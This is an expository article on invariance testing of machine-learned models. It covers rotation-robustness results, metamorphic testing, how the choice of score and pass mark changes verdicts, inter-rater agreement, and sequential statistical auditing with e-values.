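# Invariance checks on machine-learned models: why verdicts reached by hand disagree, and what automated auditing changes

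## What an invariance check is and how a verdict is reached

An invariance check tests whether a machine-learned model gives the same output when its input changes in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, such as tilting a photograph by a few degrees or rewording a sentence. The tester compares the outputs before and after the change, and if they are the same, the model is invariant to that change. Real photographs are sometimes tilted, and people phrase the same question differently, so a model without this invariance can do well on a standard test and badly in use. The check ends in a verdict, usually "invariant" or "not invariant". Two people who test the same model by hand may reach different verdicts, which is why some researchers want to automate the check.

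### One check, from the choice of angles to the verdict

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested several image classifiers on rotated pictures. One was ResNet-50, a neural network trained to name the object in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The researchers limited rotations to 30 degrees in either direction so that a rotated picture would still look much like the original to a person. They tried 31 angles in that range, one every 2 degrees, including 0. Each rotation is a transformation, meaning one concrete change to an input. The check assumes that all 31 are label-preserving, meaning that they don't change the correct answer. For example, the correct label for a photograph of a dog is still "dog" after a 20-degree rotation.

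Rotating a picture inside a fixed frame leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black. They then compared the network's predictions with the labels. ResNet-50 classified 75.96% of photographs correctly when they were upright and 67.90% when they were rotated to a random angle. It classified only 44.98% correctly at every angle on the grid. This last figure is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every transformation tried.

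To reach a verdict from these numbers, a tester has to decide how large a loss to tolerate. Suppose the tester accepts a drop of ten percentage points. ResNet-50 lost eight points on randomly tilted photographs, so it passes. But if the tester keeps the same photographs and range of angles and counts a photograph as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at every angle, the loss is 31 points and the same network fails.

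Smaller choices also affect the verdict. The angles at which the network misclassified a photograph did not form one continuous range, so a tester who tries only 10, 20 and 30 degrees can pass a photograph that fails at 12. Accuracy also dropped significantly when Engstrom and colleagues filled the corners left by rotation with black in training and with mirrored edges in testing, or the other way round. Some of what looks like sensitivity to rotation may therefore be sensitivity to the corners. They also checked whether the network failed only because rotation cuts off part of the picture. When they trained and tested a network on pictures with a black margin wide enough to prevent any loss, robust accuracy on rotations was even lower, at 23.81%.

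Later work handles these choices differently. The protocol in *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) scores the classifier separately at each angle, so a reader can see where performance starts to fall. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports average and worst-case results separately for images shifted horizontally or vertically. One of its tests checked whether a shifted image kept the same nearest match in a stored collection. With single-pixel shifts, the image model DINOv2 kept the same match less than 85% of the time on average, and less than 63% of the time when an adversary chose the shift.

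In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of pictures to models that take both images and text, and had them decide whether the second picture could be a rotation of the first. GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time on photographs and 75.55% on handwritten characters from 50 scripts. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 92.67% and 76.90%. The content of the pictures may not explain the whole gap, because they also rotated the two sets differently. They turned the photographs only by quarter turns, which leave no corners to fill, but turned the characters by 10 to 90 degrees.

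### The definition

Liao (2024), in *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, gives a formal definition that fits any check of this kind. With the letters slightly changed, a model M is invariant to a family of transformations T if

M(s(x)) = M(t(x)) for all inputs x and all transformations s and t in T.

Here x is a single input, such as a photograph, and "all inputs" means everything the model could receive, which is far more than any test set holds. T is the family the tester has chosen, for example the 31 rotations, and s and t are any two members of it, say rotations by 4 and −10 degrees. Then s(x) is the photograph after the first rotation, and M(s(x)) is the model's answer to it. The equation holds if the model gives the same answer to both rotated copies.

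With 31 rotations, each photograph has 465 pairs of copies. If one of the rotations is 0 degrees, the tester only needs to compare the answer for each of the 30 tilted copies with the answer for the upright one, because answers that all match the upright answer also match each other.

Under the strict definition, a model is not invariant if its label for even one photograph changes at one angle, so ResNet-50 fails. In practice, a verdict of "invariant" therefore nearly always means "invariant enough", and the tester has to decide how much is enough. Liao considers an ideal measure of the degree of invariance unattainable, partly because nobody can test every possible input and partly because there is no agreed function for converting the differences into a level.

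Invariance is not always desirable. Liao's example is a model that grades vegetables by size, which would be useless if size made no difference to its output. Similarly, when a program tracks a pedestrian through a video, the predicted position should move when the picture moves. Someone therefore has to decide which changes to the input should affect the output before the check can begin.

### Testing without an answer key

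In the rotation example, the testers had labels, so they could tell whether each answer was right, but often no labels are available. In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Without an automated oracle, a person has to judge each output, which is tedious for a few dozen outputs and infeasible for a few hundred thousand.

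Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs whose outputs are hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads. In a large network, checking that a route is the shortest is about as hard as finding it. But the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so a tester can run the program in both directions. If the two distances differ, the tester knows the program has a fault without knowing the true distance. A metamorphic relation is a rule like this one, which states how outputs must be related when inputs are related in a given way. Invariance is the case in which the outputs must be equal.

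The same approach works for text. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) describe a fault they found in a version of GPT-4. The model had to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). It answered "neutral", then answered "entailment" after a paraphrase that should have preserved the meaning. The two answers cannot both be right, so a program can flag the pair without knowing which one is correct. In this case "neutral" was correct, because the hypothesis was that a man was performing, and the premise did not rule out that he was playing at home.

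An invariance check needs no labels, so a tester can use any available text. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) replaced one place name with another in unlabelled tweets to airlines, a change that should not affect whether a tweet is positive or negative. Five sentiment models of that time, three of them commercial products, changed their predictions in 6.4% to 20.8% of cases.

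A metamorphic relation is still a weaker test than an answer key, because a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes. It can also produce false alarms. If a paraphrase changes the meaning of a sentence, the model may be right to change its answer, but the tester will report a failure. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay on how to train testers, describes oracles in general as useful aids that sometimes lead to the wrong decision. Its practical question is how to specify a test so that a junior tester or a computer could run it and correctly tell whether the program passed.

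### The claim that testing by hand gives inconsistent verdicts

In the introduction to *ML4ML*, Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021) wrote that deciding by hand whether a model is invariant can take a lot of data and time, and "typically leads to inconsistent judgement". They therefore thought it highly desirable to standardise and automate the process. They asserted the inconsistency there without measuring it or citing anyone who had. Liao repeated the point in the 2024 thesis, again as a reason to build an automated tester and not as a finding.

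It is also a little unclear who is inconsistent with whom. The sentence could mean that two testers disagree about the same results, that one tester's judgment changes from week to week, or that two teams reach different verdicts because they set up different checks. The ResNet-50 figures make the third reading plausible, since an average score and a worst-case score can lead to opposite verdicts. But the figures don't measure how often real testers disagree, so they don't support the word "typically".

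The proposed remedy has two parts, standardisation and automation. In ad hoc testing, the tester chooses the cases, scores and stopping point along the way. A procedure is standardised when its cases, scores and pass marks are fixed in advance, and automated when a machine carries it out. A procedure can be standardised without being automated. For example, when Liao and colleagues needed verdicts on a collection of neural networks for *ML4ML*, they wrote down four conditions that a network should meet to count as invariant, and three specialists applied them by hand. One condition was that the network's training had covered the whole range of rotations under test. The guideline still left room for judgement, since another condition, "no obvious overfitting", required a person to inspect a curve.

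Many checks combine automated and manual work. In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), a program rotated each photograph to six fixed angles and passed the copies to Gemma-3, a model that describes pictures, but people coded the final evaluation. Cho and colleagues automated the whole run with a program that alters the text, queries the model and compares the answers, though people chose the rules beforehand.

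Testing can also be automated without being standardised. A language model that devises its own tests and chooses each one based on the last answer is still testing ad hoc. Evidence that a fixed procedure makes verdicts more consistent is therefore not necessarily evidence for replacing people, and a machine that improvises its procedure may be no more consistent than they are.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

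To find out whether testers are inconsistent, one needs a measure of agreement. The obvious candidate is the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict, but it can flatter them. If both judges call nearly everything "invariant", they will agree most of the time even if neither has looked at the models. Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, known as kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

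Suppose two judges each give a verdict on 50 models. Both say "invariant" for 35 of them and both say "not invariant" for 5. They disagree on the other 10, with each judge saying "not invariant" for 5 of those. They agree on 40 of the 50, so observed agreement is 0.80.

Each judge called 40 of the 50 models, or 80%, invariant. Two judges giving verdicts at random in those proportions would both say "invariant" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of cases and both say "not invariant" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. The judges actually agreed on 0.80 of the models, which gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. Their agreement was therefore about 38% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

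Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when judges agree less often than chance would predict. It depends heavily on the mix of verdicts. If the judges had agreed on 20 "invariant" and 20 "not invariant" models, with the same 10 splits, observed agreement would still be 0.80. But each judge would have used the two verdicts equally often, so chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. A raw agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the mix of verdicts.

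### Consistency and correctness

Kappa between two testers measures consistency, which is whether they reach the same verdict, but they can agree on a verdict that is wrong. For example, a network may classify tilted objects well but make errors when an image has black corners. If two testers rotate the images and fill the corners with black, both will report that the network is sensitive to rotation, when the black corners caused the errors. A program that repeats the same steps on the same data will reach the same verdict every time, even if the steps were badly chosen, so repeatability alone is a weak reason to trust an automated check's verdicts.

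Models show the same split. Qiu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on pairs of handwritten English letters and found that it always answered "no" when asked whether one was a rotated copy of the other. It therefore missed every rotated copy and correctly rejected every different letter. Its output was completely stable, but it was right on exactly half the pairs, which is the average for random guessing.

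Robust accuracy combines invariance and correctness in one number, since a photograph counts only if the network classifies it correctly at every angle. A perfectly invariant ResNet-50 that was no better at upright photographs would therefore score 75.96%, not 100%. Of the photographs that the real network classified correctly when upright, about 59% were classified correctly at every angle on the grid (44.98 divided by 75.96). This percentage is a closer measure of invariance than robust accuracy is.

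We can check a model's answers against labels, but no such labels exist for verdicts about invariance. Liao and colleagues acknowledged this and used the majority vote of their three specialists as a substitute, which works only as long as the majority does not share a mistake.

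## Formal analysis: the choices that the definition leaves to the tester

Hardly any network meets the strict definition of invariance, so testers measure how far a network falls short. They have to choose the transformations, the score and the pass mark themselves, because the definition does not specify them. Two testers can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same network without either making a mistake.

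### Why there is no true level to measure

In *ML4ML*, Liao and colleagues define invariance using sets of inputs that are "largely similar" but differ in one respect, such as copies of a photograph at different tilts. An ideal function would take a model and all the sets and return a level of inconsistency. They give three reasons why nobody can obtain this level: collecting all the sets in full is hard, "largely similar" is imprecise and subjective, and the function itself has no ground truth.

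More data helps only with collecting the sets. A tester who had every photograph ever taken would still have to decide which ones belong together and how to add up the failures.

Besides being vague, "largely similar" allows small changes to add up to a large one. A handwritten 6 looks much the same after each one-degree rotation, but 180 of them turn it into a 9. A model whose answer never changed after a one-degree rotation, from any starting angle, would have to give 6 and 9 the same label. Testers avoid this by starting with upright pictures and rotating them only up to some angle, which they have to choose.

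### Range and spacing

*ML4ML* alone gives two different sets of rotation angles. Liao and colleagues illustrate the method with rotations from −90 to 90 degrees in steps of 3, but their experiments used −15 to 15 degrees in steps of 1. Engstrom and colleagues used −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 2.

Suppose a network keeps its upright answer at every tilt up to and including 10 degrees and changes it at every larger tilt. The share of tilted copies on which the answer stays the same then depends on the grid:

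| Range | Step | Tilted copies per photograph | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10° | 1° | 20 | 100% |
| ±15° | 1° | 30 | 66.7% |
| ±30° | 2° | 30 | 33.3% |
| ±90° | 3° | 60 | 10% |

The network is the same in every row. Liao uses a similar case, a model that works well at tilts below 10 degrees and badly at larger ones, to argue that a poor average does not make a model useless. A camera bolted to a wall may never tilt by 10 degrees, whereas a hand-held phone often will.

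Spacing matters most when a photograph counts only if the network passes at every angle. Each angle added to the grid is then another chance to fail, so a tester who halves the step over the same range will report the same score or a lower one for the same network.

### Consistency or correctness

Liao and colleagues use a simple score as their baseline. With m photographs and n transformations, it is

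score = (1/m) × Σᵢ Πⱼ f(i, j)

Here f(i, j) is 1 if the model passes on the j-th copy of photograph i and 0 if it fails. The product Πⱼ over all n copies is 1 only if the model passes on every copy. The sum counts the photographs for which the product is 1, and dividing by m gives their share.

The formula doesn't specify what counts as a pass. The tester can require the model to repeat its answer to the original photograph, so that the score measures consistency, or to give the correct label, so that it measures robust accuracy. Liao notes that researchers normally use the label, which keeps invariance tests in line with ordinary accuracy tests. When the correct answer should change with the input, as with the position of a pedestrian in a shifted picture, the tester also transforms the label and compares the model's answer with the transformed label.

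The two versions can give opposite results. A model that labels every photograph "cat" is perfectly invariant, so on a test set containing only dogs it scores 100% for consistency and zero for robust accuracy.

For ordinary networks, the gap between consistency and robust accuracy is smaller, and equals the share of photographs to which the network gives the same wrong label at every angle. ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 44.98% and misclassified 24.04% of photographs when they were upright. Its consistency therefore lies between 44.98%, if it never gives the same wrong label at every angle, and 69.02%, if it does so for every photograph it misclassifies upright. A tester with a pass mark of 50% would fail it on robust accuracy but might well pass it on consistency. Someone deciding whether to use the network probably wants robust accuracy, while someone studying how rotation affects it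 wants consistency.

### Product or mean

Liao and colleagues point out that a tester could also replace the product in the formula with a mean, which gives partial credit for each photograph. Suppose a tester rotates 300 photographs to 30 angles each and collects 9,000 answers from each of three hypothetical networks, and each network gets 300 answers wrong. The first network gets every photograph wrong at exactly one angle, with the errors spread evenly over the angles. The second gets ten photographs wrong at all 30 angles and makes no errors on the rest. The third gets every photograph wrong at 12 degrees and makes no errors at other angles.

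| Pattern of failures | Mean score | Product score | Accuracy at the worst single angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scattered failure per photograph | 96.7% | 0% | 96.7% |
| Ten bad photographs | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| One bad angle | 96.7% | 0% | 0% |

With a pass mark of 95%, a tester who uses the mean passes all three networks, and a tester who uses the product passes only the one with ten bad photographs. Both calculations are correct. If tilts happen by chance and all 30 angles are equally likely, the mean is the better guide, since any of these networks will give a user an error on one photograph in 30. But an attacker who can choose the angle can make the network with scattered failures fail on every photograph, and the product score reflects that.

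The two scores constrain each other a little. The product score is never higher than the mean. It is never lower than 1 − n(1 − mean), because each wrong answer can make at most one photograph fail. With 30 angles, a mean of 99% therefore guarantees a product score of at least 70%, but the lower bound is about zero when the mean is 96.7%.

### Other scores, and how much the choice matters

Some scores ignore the model's final answers altogether. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) introduces a Background Sensitivity Index, which uses the list of numbers that a network computes to represent a picture:

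BSI = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖ / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

For one species of bird, μ_A and μ_B are the average representations on two kinds of background, and σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much the representations vary around those averages. A low index means changing the background moves the representation little compared with its usual variation. But a small move can still change the label of a picture near the boundary between two labels, and a large move may change no labels. The index and robust accuracy can therefore rank two networks in opposite orders.

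*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two new scores and compares them with older ones against criteria for a good score. One criterion is that a score should itself be invariant to "inessential" transformations of the model or the data. Both new scores rate highly, but the ratings are qualitative. Deciding which changes are inessential also requires the kind of judgement on which the testers disagreed.

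Two analyses of rankings from outside invariance testing suggest that how much the choice of score matters in practice varies. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) recalculated a competition's ranking with different values for two constants in the scoring formula. The official winner stayed first only within a narrow band around the official values. Agreement with the official ranking, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones), averaged 0.61, so about four in five pairs of teams kept their order.

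*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) gives a more reassuring result. It ranks language models by how much their register shifts with the prompt, using a formula with four constants set by judgement. Every alternative rule that combined the same kind of measures agreed with the published ranking at a tau of 0.79 or more and kept the same four models at the top. One component of the formula, used alone, gave a tau of only 0.21. A tester therefore cannot assume either that changing the score will overturn a ranking or that it won't.

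### The pass mark and the use

The strict definition supplies only one pass mark, 100%. Liao and colleagues needed a lower one for their baseline, so they used networks that their three specialists had already labelled to search for a suitable mark. This lower mark therefore depends on the specialists and on the written guideline they followed.

No pass mark for robust accuracy could have reproduced all the specialists' verdicts. *ML4ML* describes twelve networks with robust accuracies between 64.3% and 68.0%, of which the specialists labelled five invariant and seven not. They labelled one network with 65.5% invariant, but not another with 67.7%. The second had been trained on tilts of up to 10 degrees, but the test went up to 15, and the guideline required training to cover the whole range. A tester using a pass mark of 66% would reverse both verdicts, even though the tester and the specialists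 had each followed their own rule correctly.

A pass mark also depends on what the model is for. In the view of Liao and colleagues, a model's level of invariance is a general quality, so testers should give it the same score whatever its intended use. The level required may differ between uses, such as finding vegetables in photographs and finding people in security footage. For now, they leave developers to set those requirements.

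The two are hard to keep apart, though, because the score already contains assumptions about use. A tester who averages over ±15 degrees in equal steps treats every tilt in that range as equally likely and every larger tilt as impossible. If 95% of the photographs in some application tilt by 10 degrees or less, the network that changes its answer beyond 10 degrees will keep its upright answer for at least 95% of them, so the 66.7% in the table is the wrong figure for that application.

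### Variations without a natural scale

Liao calls a variation definable if it is explicitly described, quantified and systematically controlled. Rotation is definable because 12 degrees means the same thing for every photograph and a tester can increase the angle in steps. Two testers may choose different ranges of angles, but they can state the difference exactly and repeat each other's tests.

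Changes of background do not meet this standard on their own. No obvious number measures how different a kitchen is from a beach, and people judge such differences subjectively and according to context. As a result, tests of "background robustness" can use very different backgrounds. In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) cut objects out of photographs and placed them on real scenes, textures, plain white, plain black and random noise. A tester who used only the plain backgrounds could reach a different verdict from one who used only the scenes.

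Changes of style, such as clothing, hair or age, are harder still, because a tester often cannot apply them to an existing photograph. The tester can instead compare groups of photographs, and Liao gives the example of a collection of faces divided into four ethnic groups. But the groups contain different people and may differ in several ways at once, so a gap in accuracy does not isolate the effect of one change. An image generator can produce the same face at several ages, but the tester then has to check that nothing else about the face has changed.

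### Ordering backgrounds by meaning

Liao, Zhang and Chen (2022), in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, used how often things appear together in pictures to build a scale for backgrounds. They needed a scale because they judge a model from its variance matrix, a grid showing how much the model's response differs between each pair of transformations. For rotation, the rows and columns are ordered by angle, so neighbouring cells describe similar comparisons and an abrupt change in the pattern may point to a problem. If backgrounds are in arbitrary order, reshuffling them changes the pattern even though the model's responses are the same.

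Their method starts with image-recognition models that list the contents of each picture as keywords, such as "sky" and "tree". A program then counts how often keywords occur together in a large collection and calculates the "confidence" of each link:

confidence(a → b) = (pictures containing both a and b) / (pictures containing a)

Suppose 200 pictures contain a boat, 400 contain water and 160 contain both. The link from boat to water has a confidence of 80%, and the link from water to boat has a confidence of 40%. Because confidence depends on direction, the researchers always measure distance outwards from the original picture.

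The distance between two keywords depends on the shortest path of links between them. When a picture yields only a few keywords, the program follows the links to find more. In one example, "sky" and "tree" lead to "earth", "field road" and "water", and those lead to further keywords. The program looks for backgrounds that contain any of these keywords and discards any that show the same kind of object as the one under test. It then pastes the object onto the remaining backgrounds. The distances are unevenly spaced, so a final step smooths the results into a regular grid.

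Another tester can repeat all of this, but it still depends on judgement. Liao and colleagues offer two kinds of distance, the number of links on the path and a combination of the links' confidences, such as the product, and these can give different orders. If "sky" has a single link to "water" with a confidence of 20%, and reaches "meadow" through two links of 90% each, water is closer by number of links and meadow is closer by confidence (81% against 20%). The order also depends on the collection, since boats and water go together more often in holiday photographs than in a dealer's catalogue.

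The tester must also decide how many rounds of new keywords to allow. For a picture of a fish, the researchers compared three sets of backgrounds by eye. Random selection produced too many implausible scenes, and the original keywords alone produced a set biased towards paintings, water and trees. They preferred the set from the fourth round because it had a better balance of plausible and implausible scenes.

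In 2025, Liao and Chen published a revised version of *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity* that measures distance differently. The keyword links still help to select the backgrounds, but a group of vision models now measures how far each test picture is from the original. The revised method also requires test pictures to meet a threshold for realism. The definition of invariance gives no reason to prefer either way of measuring distance.

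### Whether a fixed convention solves the problem

Testers could end the disagreements described so far by agreeing on a convention, and Liao calls for standardised frameworks, methods and terminology. For example, they could all use the same photographs, tilt them by up to 15 degrees in one-degree steps, require the correct label at every angle and set the pass mark at 60%. Any two testers who followed these rules without mistakes would reach the same verdict on the same network.

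The shared verdict may still be wrong for a particular use. Every tester will pass a network that labels everything correctly up to 45 degrees and nothing beyond, including a tester at a firm that sorts scanned pages, some of which arrive sideways. A network that fails beyond 10 degrees will score zero, and every tester will reject it, including one whose fixed camera never tilts by more than two degrees. To judge whether the convention suits them, these testers would need to know which tilts occur in their work and how serious an error would be, and they can't learn either from agreeing with other testers.

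A convention can also produce agreement by narrowing the test. Liao and Chen found that their annotators agreed most when the test used only the backgrounds nearest to the original, which were also the least diverse set by their measure.

Testers can avoid part of the problem by publishing more than a verdict. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* recommends that future competitions either put the parts of a score on a common scale or report how the ranking changes under a range of weights. For rotation, a tester could publish the result for each photograph at each angle, so that readers could apply their own range, score and pass mark. This would work less well for backgrounds, because readers would first have to accept the tester's way of ordering them.

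## Statistical analysis: conclusions from small, hand-picked test sets

Testers who agree on the transformations, the score and the pass mark can still reach different verdicts, because each sees only a sample of cases. Suppose a model handles 90% of all possible cases correctly. Two testers each draw 20 cases at random and pass the model if it gets at least 18 right. Each has a 68% chance of passing it, so they will reach different verdicts about 44% of the time.

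Small samples are common where an expert has to score every case. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners often work with as few as 10 to 50 cases. They also tend to use the results so far to choose the next case and decide when to stop, which ordinary statistical methods do not account for.

### What a significance test assumes

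A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester keeps unless the evidence against it is strong. Here the claim might be that the model handles at least 90% of cases correctly. The tester calculates how often a model that is right exactly 90% of the time would do at least as badly as the model under test, and rejects the claim if the answer is 5% or less. With 20 random cases, five failures are enough to reject it, because a model that just meets the target fails five or more in only 4.3% of samples. Rejecting the claim in those samples is a false positive, because the claim is true.

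The calculation holds only if the tester fixed the number of cases at 20 beforehand, drew them at random and ran one test at the end. The cases must also be independent of each other.

Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, propose treating black-box audits, in which the auditor can only send inputs to a model and observe the outputs, as hypothesis tests. Under this approach, an audit has four parts: the evidence, a rule for turning it into a decision, a tolerance for false positives, and assumptions about how the model produced the evidence. They compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption because the null hypothesis determines who has to prove their case.

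The verdict can depend on what the tester presumes. A tester who presumes that the model meets a 90% target will not reject it after 16 correct answers out of 20. If the tester instead presumes that it falls short, even 20 out of 20 is not enough to pass it, because a model just below the target would get all 20 right about 12% of the time. Passing it would take 29 correct answers in a row. Cen and Alur leave for future work audits that choose each input after seeing earlier outputs.

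Reporting an accuracy with an error bar instead of a verdict doesn't avoid the problem of small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual formula gives an error bar of zero width when a model gets every question right, even on a ten-question test. They simulated 80,000 test sets of 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the formula's intervals, which should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time, did so only 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often with fewer questions. The Wilson interval, one alternative they recommend, runs from 72% to 100% for a model that answers all ten of ten questions correctly.

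They also simulated questions that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, and found that the usual formula failed on small sets even with a correction for grouping. Rotated copies of a photograph are related in the same way. Ten photographs at 30 angles each give 300 results, but a tester may learn much less about other photographs from them than from 300 separate photographs.

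### Repeated looks at the data

Many testers run a few cases, look at the result and add more if it is unclear. Each look is another chance for a false positive. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the classic figures, for a trial that compares two equally good treatments and tests for a difference at the 5% level at regular intervals:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
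|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

The chance of a false positive keeps growing with each look at the data, but more slowly than it would with fresh data each time, because each look reuses the earlier results. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, point out that with most standard tests, a researcher who keeps collecting data until the result is significant will eventually succeed, even if there is nothing to find.

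Testing repeatedly as cases are added inflates the false-positive rate substantially even with 10 to 50 cases. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites simulations in which researchers tested after every 10 observations, up to 50, and the false-positive rate rose to as much as 14.3%. In *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, Szucs (2016) simulated a researcher who starts with 6 cases and tests again after each new one. The rate passed 10% by the tenth case and 15% by about the sixteenth.

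Extra looks also make a tester more likely to catch a real fault, and stopping early saves money, so a ban on extra looks would give up both benefits and be hard to enforce. Pocock's remedy is to require a stricter significance level at each look. A researcher who plans ten looks, for example, should stop only for a result significant at about the 1% level. This keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%, but it requires fixing the number of looks in advance, which an ad hoc tester doesn't do. Pocock found the same difficulty in medicine. Of 40 cancer trials surveyed, 33 had analysed results while the trial was running. Of the 38 whose investigators answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

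### Choosing cases after seeing results

Discarding cases can raise the false-positive rate more than adding them. Szucs generated samples with no real effect and removed the observations that least fitted the hoped-for result. Removing two raised the false-positive rate above 13% at every sample size he tried, and removing three raised it above 25% for samples of 7 to 23. Even when he swapped randomly chosen cases in a sample of 16 for new ones, testing again after each swap, the rate passed 10% after four swaps.

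Bias from discarding test cases is hard to avoid because testers have good reasons to discard some. For example, a tester may remove a paraphrase that changed a sentence's meaning. But if the tester rereads only the paraphrases the model failed, faulty ones it passed will stay in the results and make the model look better than it is.

Searching for failures biases the measured failure rate upward. Suppose a tester finds that a model fails on a sentence with "not" in it, writes more such sentences and ends up with six failures in ten cases. The tester has probably found a real weakness, but 60% is not an estimate of how often the model fails in general. Another tester who happened to start with place names might have seen no failures.

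### Many checks at once

A tester who runs many checks will find failures by chance. If each of 108 checks has a 5% chance of flagging a faultless model, the expected number of false positives is 108 × 0.05 = 5.4. The chance of at least one false positive in k independent checks is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten checks and 99.6% for 108.

False positives also make testers disagree. If two testers run the same 108 checks on separate samples, and the model has no weaknesses, each will flag about five checks, but the expected number flagged by both is only 0.27 (108 × 0.05 × 0.05). Their lists of supposed weaknesses will usually have nothing in common.

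The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of checks, so each of the 108 must meet a level of about 0.05%. With 20 cases per check and a 90% target, the tester then needs eight failures to reject instead of five, and so will miss more real faults. To apply the correction, the tester must also count every check, including those that found no fault. Cen and Alur note that the problem gets worse when the number of audits is unknown at the start and depends on the results of earlier ones.

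### Two null hypotheses for one audit

Zhou and colleagues ask what a tester can validly conclude while choosing cases freely and stopping at any time. The tester cannot estimate average accuracy from these cases, because they were chosen to be hard. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask whether the model has a failure mode, which they define as a subgroup that makes up at least a set share of all inputs (5% in their experiments) and on which the model's average score is below a target.

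Finding a failure mode shows that a model isn't robust, but finding none may mean only that the tester looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues therefore set up two null hypotheses. The model's null is that no failure mode exists, and rejecting it means the model has failed the audit. The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will reach a failure mode within m cases and stay on failing subgroups from then on. Rejecting it means the model has passed this particular audit.

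Any collection of inputs counts as a subgroup if it is large enough. Suppose the accuracy target is 90%, the minimum subgroup size is 5% of inputs, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. If the model gets more than 0.5% of all inputs wrong, someone could in principle combine those errors with enough correct cases to make up 5% of inputs, and the model would be right on less than 90% of that group. Few models therefore strictly satisfy the null hypothesis that accuracy meets the target in every subgroup. In practice, what an audit can detect depends on which groupings the auditor can recognise.

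### Testing by betting

To test the model's null, the auditor places a series of bets against the model, starting with a stake of 1. In each round the auditor names a subgroup, draws a case from it at random and scores the answer. The stake is then multiplied by

(probability of this result under the alternative) / (probability of this result at the target).

The alternative is the accuracy the auditor suspects the model has on a failing subgroup. With a target of 90% and an alternative of 70%, a failure multiplies the stake by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 and a success multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis for the model once the stake reaches 20.

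After four failures and five successes, the stake is 3⁴ × 0.778⁵, or about 23, so the auditor rejects. If the fourth failure comes only at the tenth case, the stake is about 17.9 and the audit continues. The same arithmetic gives the latest point at which each number of failures is enough:

| Failures | Enough to reject within the first |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4 cases |
| 4 | 9 cases |
| 5 | 14 cases |
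| 6 | 20 cases |

These bets are fair when the model exactly meets the 90% target on the chosen subgroup, because the average multiplier is then 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.778 = 1. If the model is more accurate than that, the stake shrinks on average. At 70% accuracy, the average multiplier is 1.44. If the model's null hypothesis is true, the model meets the target on every subgroup the auditor may choose, so no way of choosing subgroups can make the stake grow on average. The auditor can use everything learned so far to pick the next bet, because that bet is still fair or unfavorable to the auditor given that history.

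A stake of this kind is an e-process. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) defines this as a sequence of non-negative numbers whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 when the test stops, whatever the stopping rule. The rule can use only the data seen so far.

The limit on false positives follows from that definition. Suppose the auditor stops as soon as the stake reaches 20, or gives up before then. If the stake reached 20 more than 5% of the time under a true null, its average on stopping would be above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which the definition rules out. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%. This result, Ville's inequality, holds even if the auditor has not planned the number of looks. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which applies the same rule to models that read stock-price charts, lists "the budget ran out" and "the run looked done" among the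 acceptable reasons for stopping.

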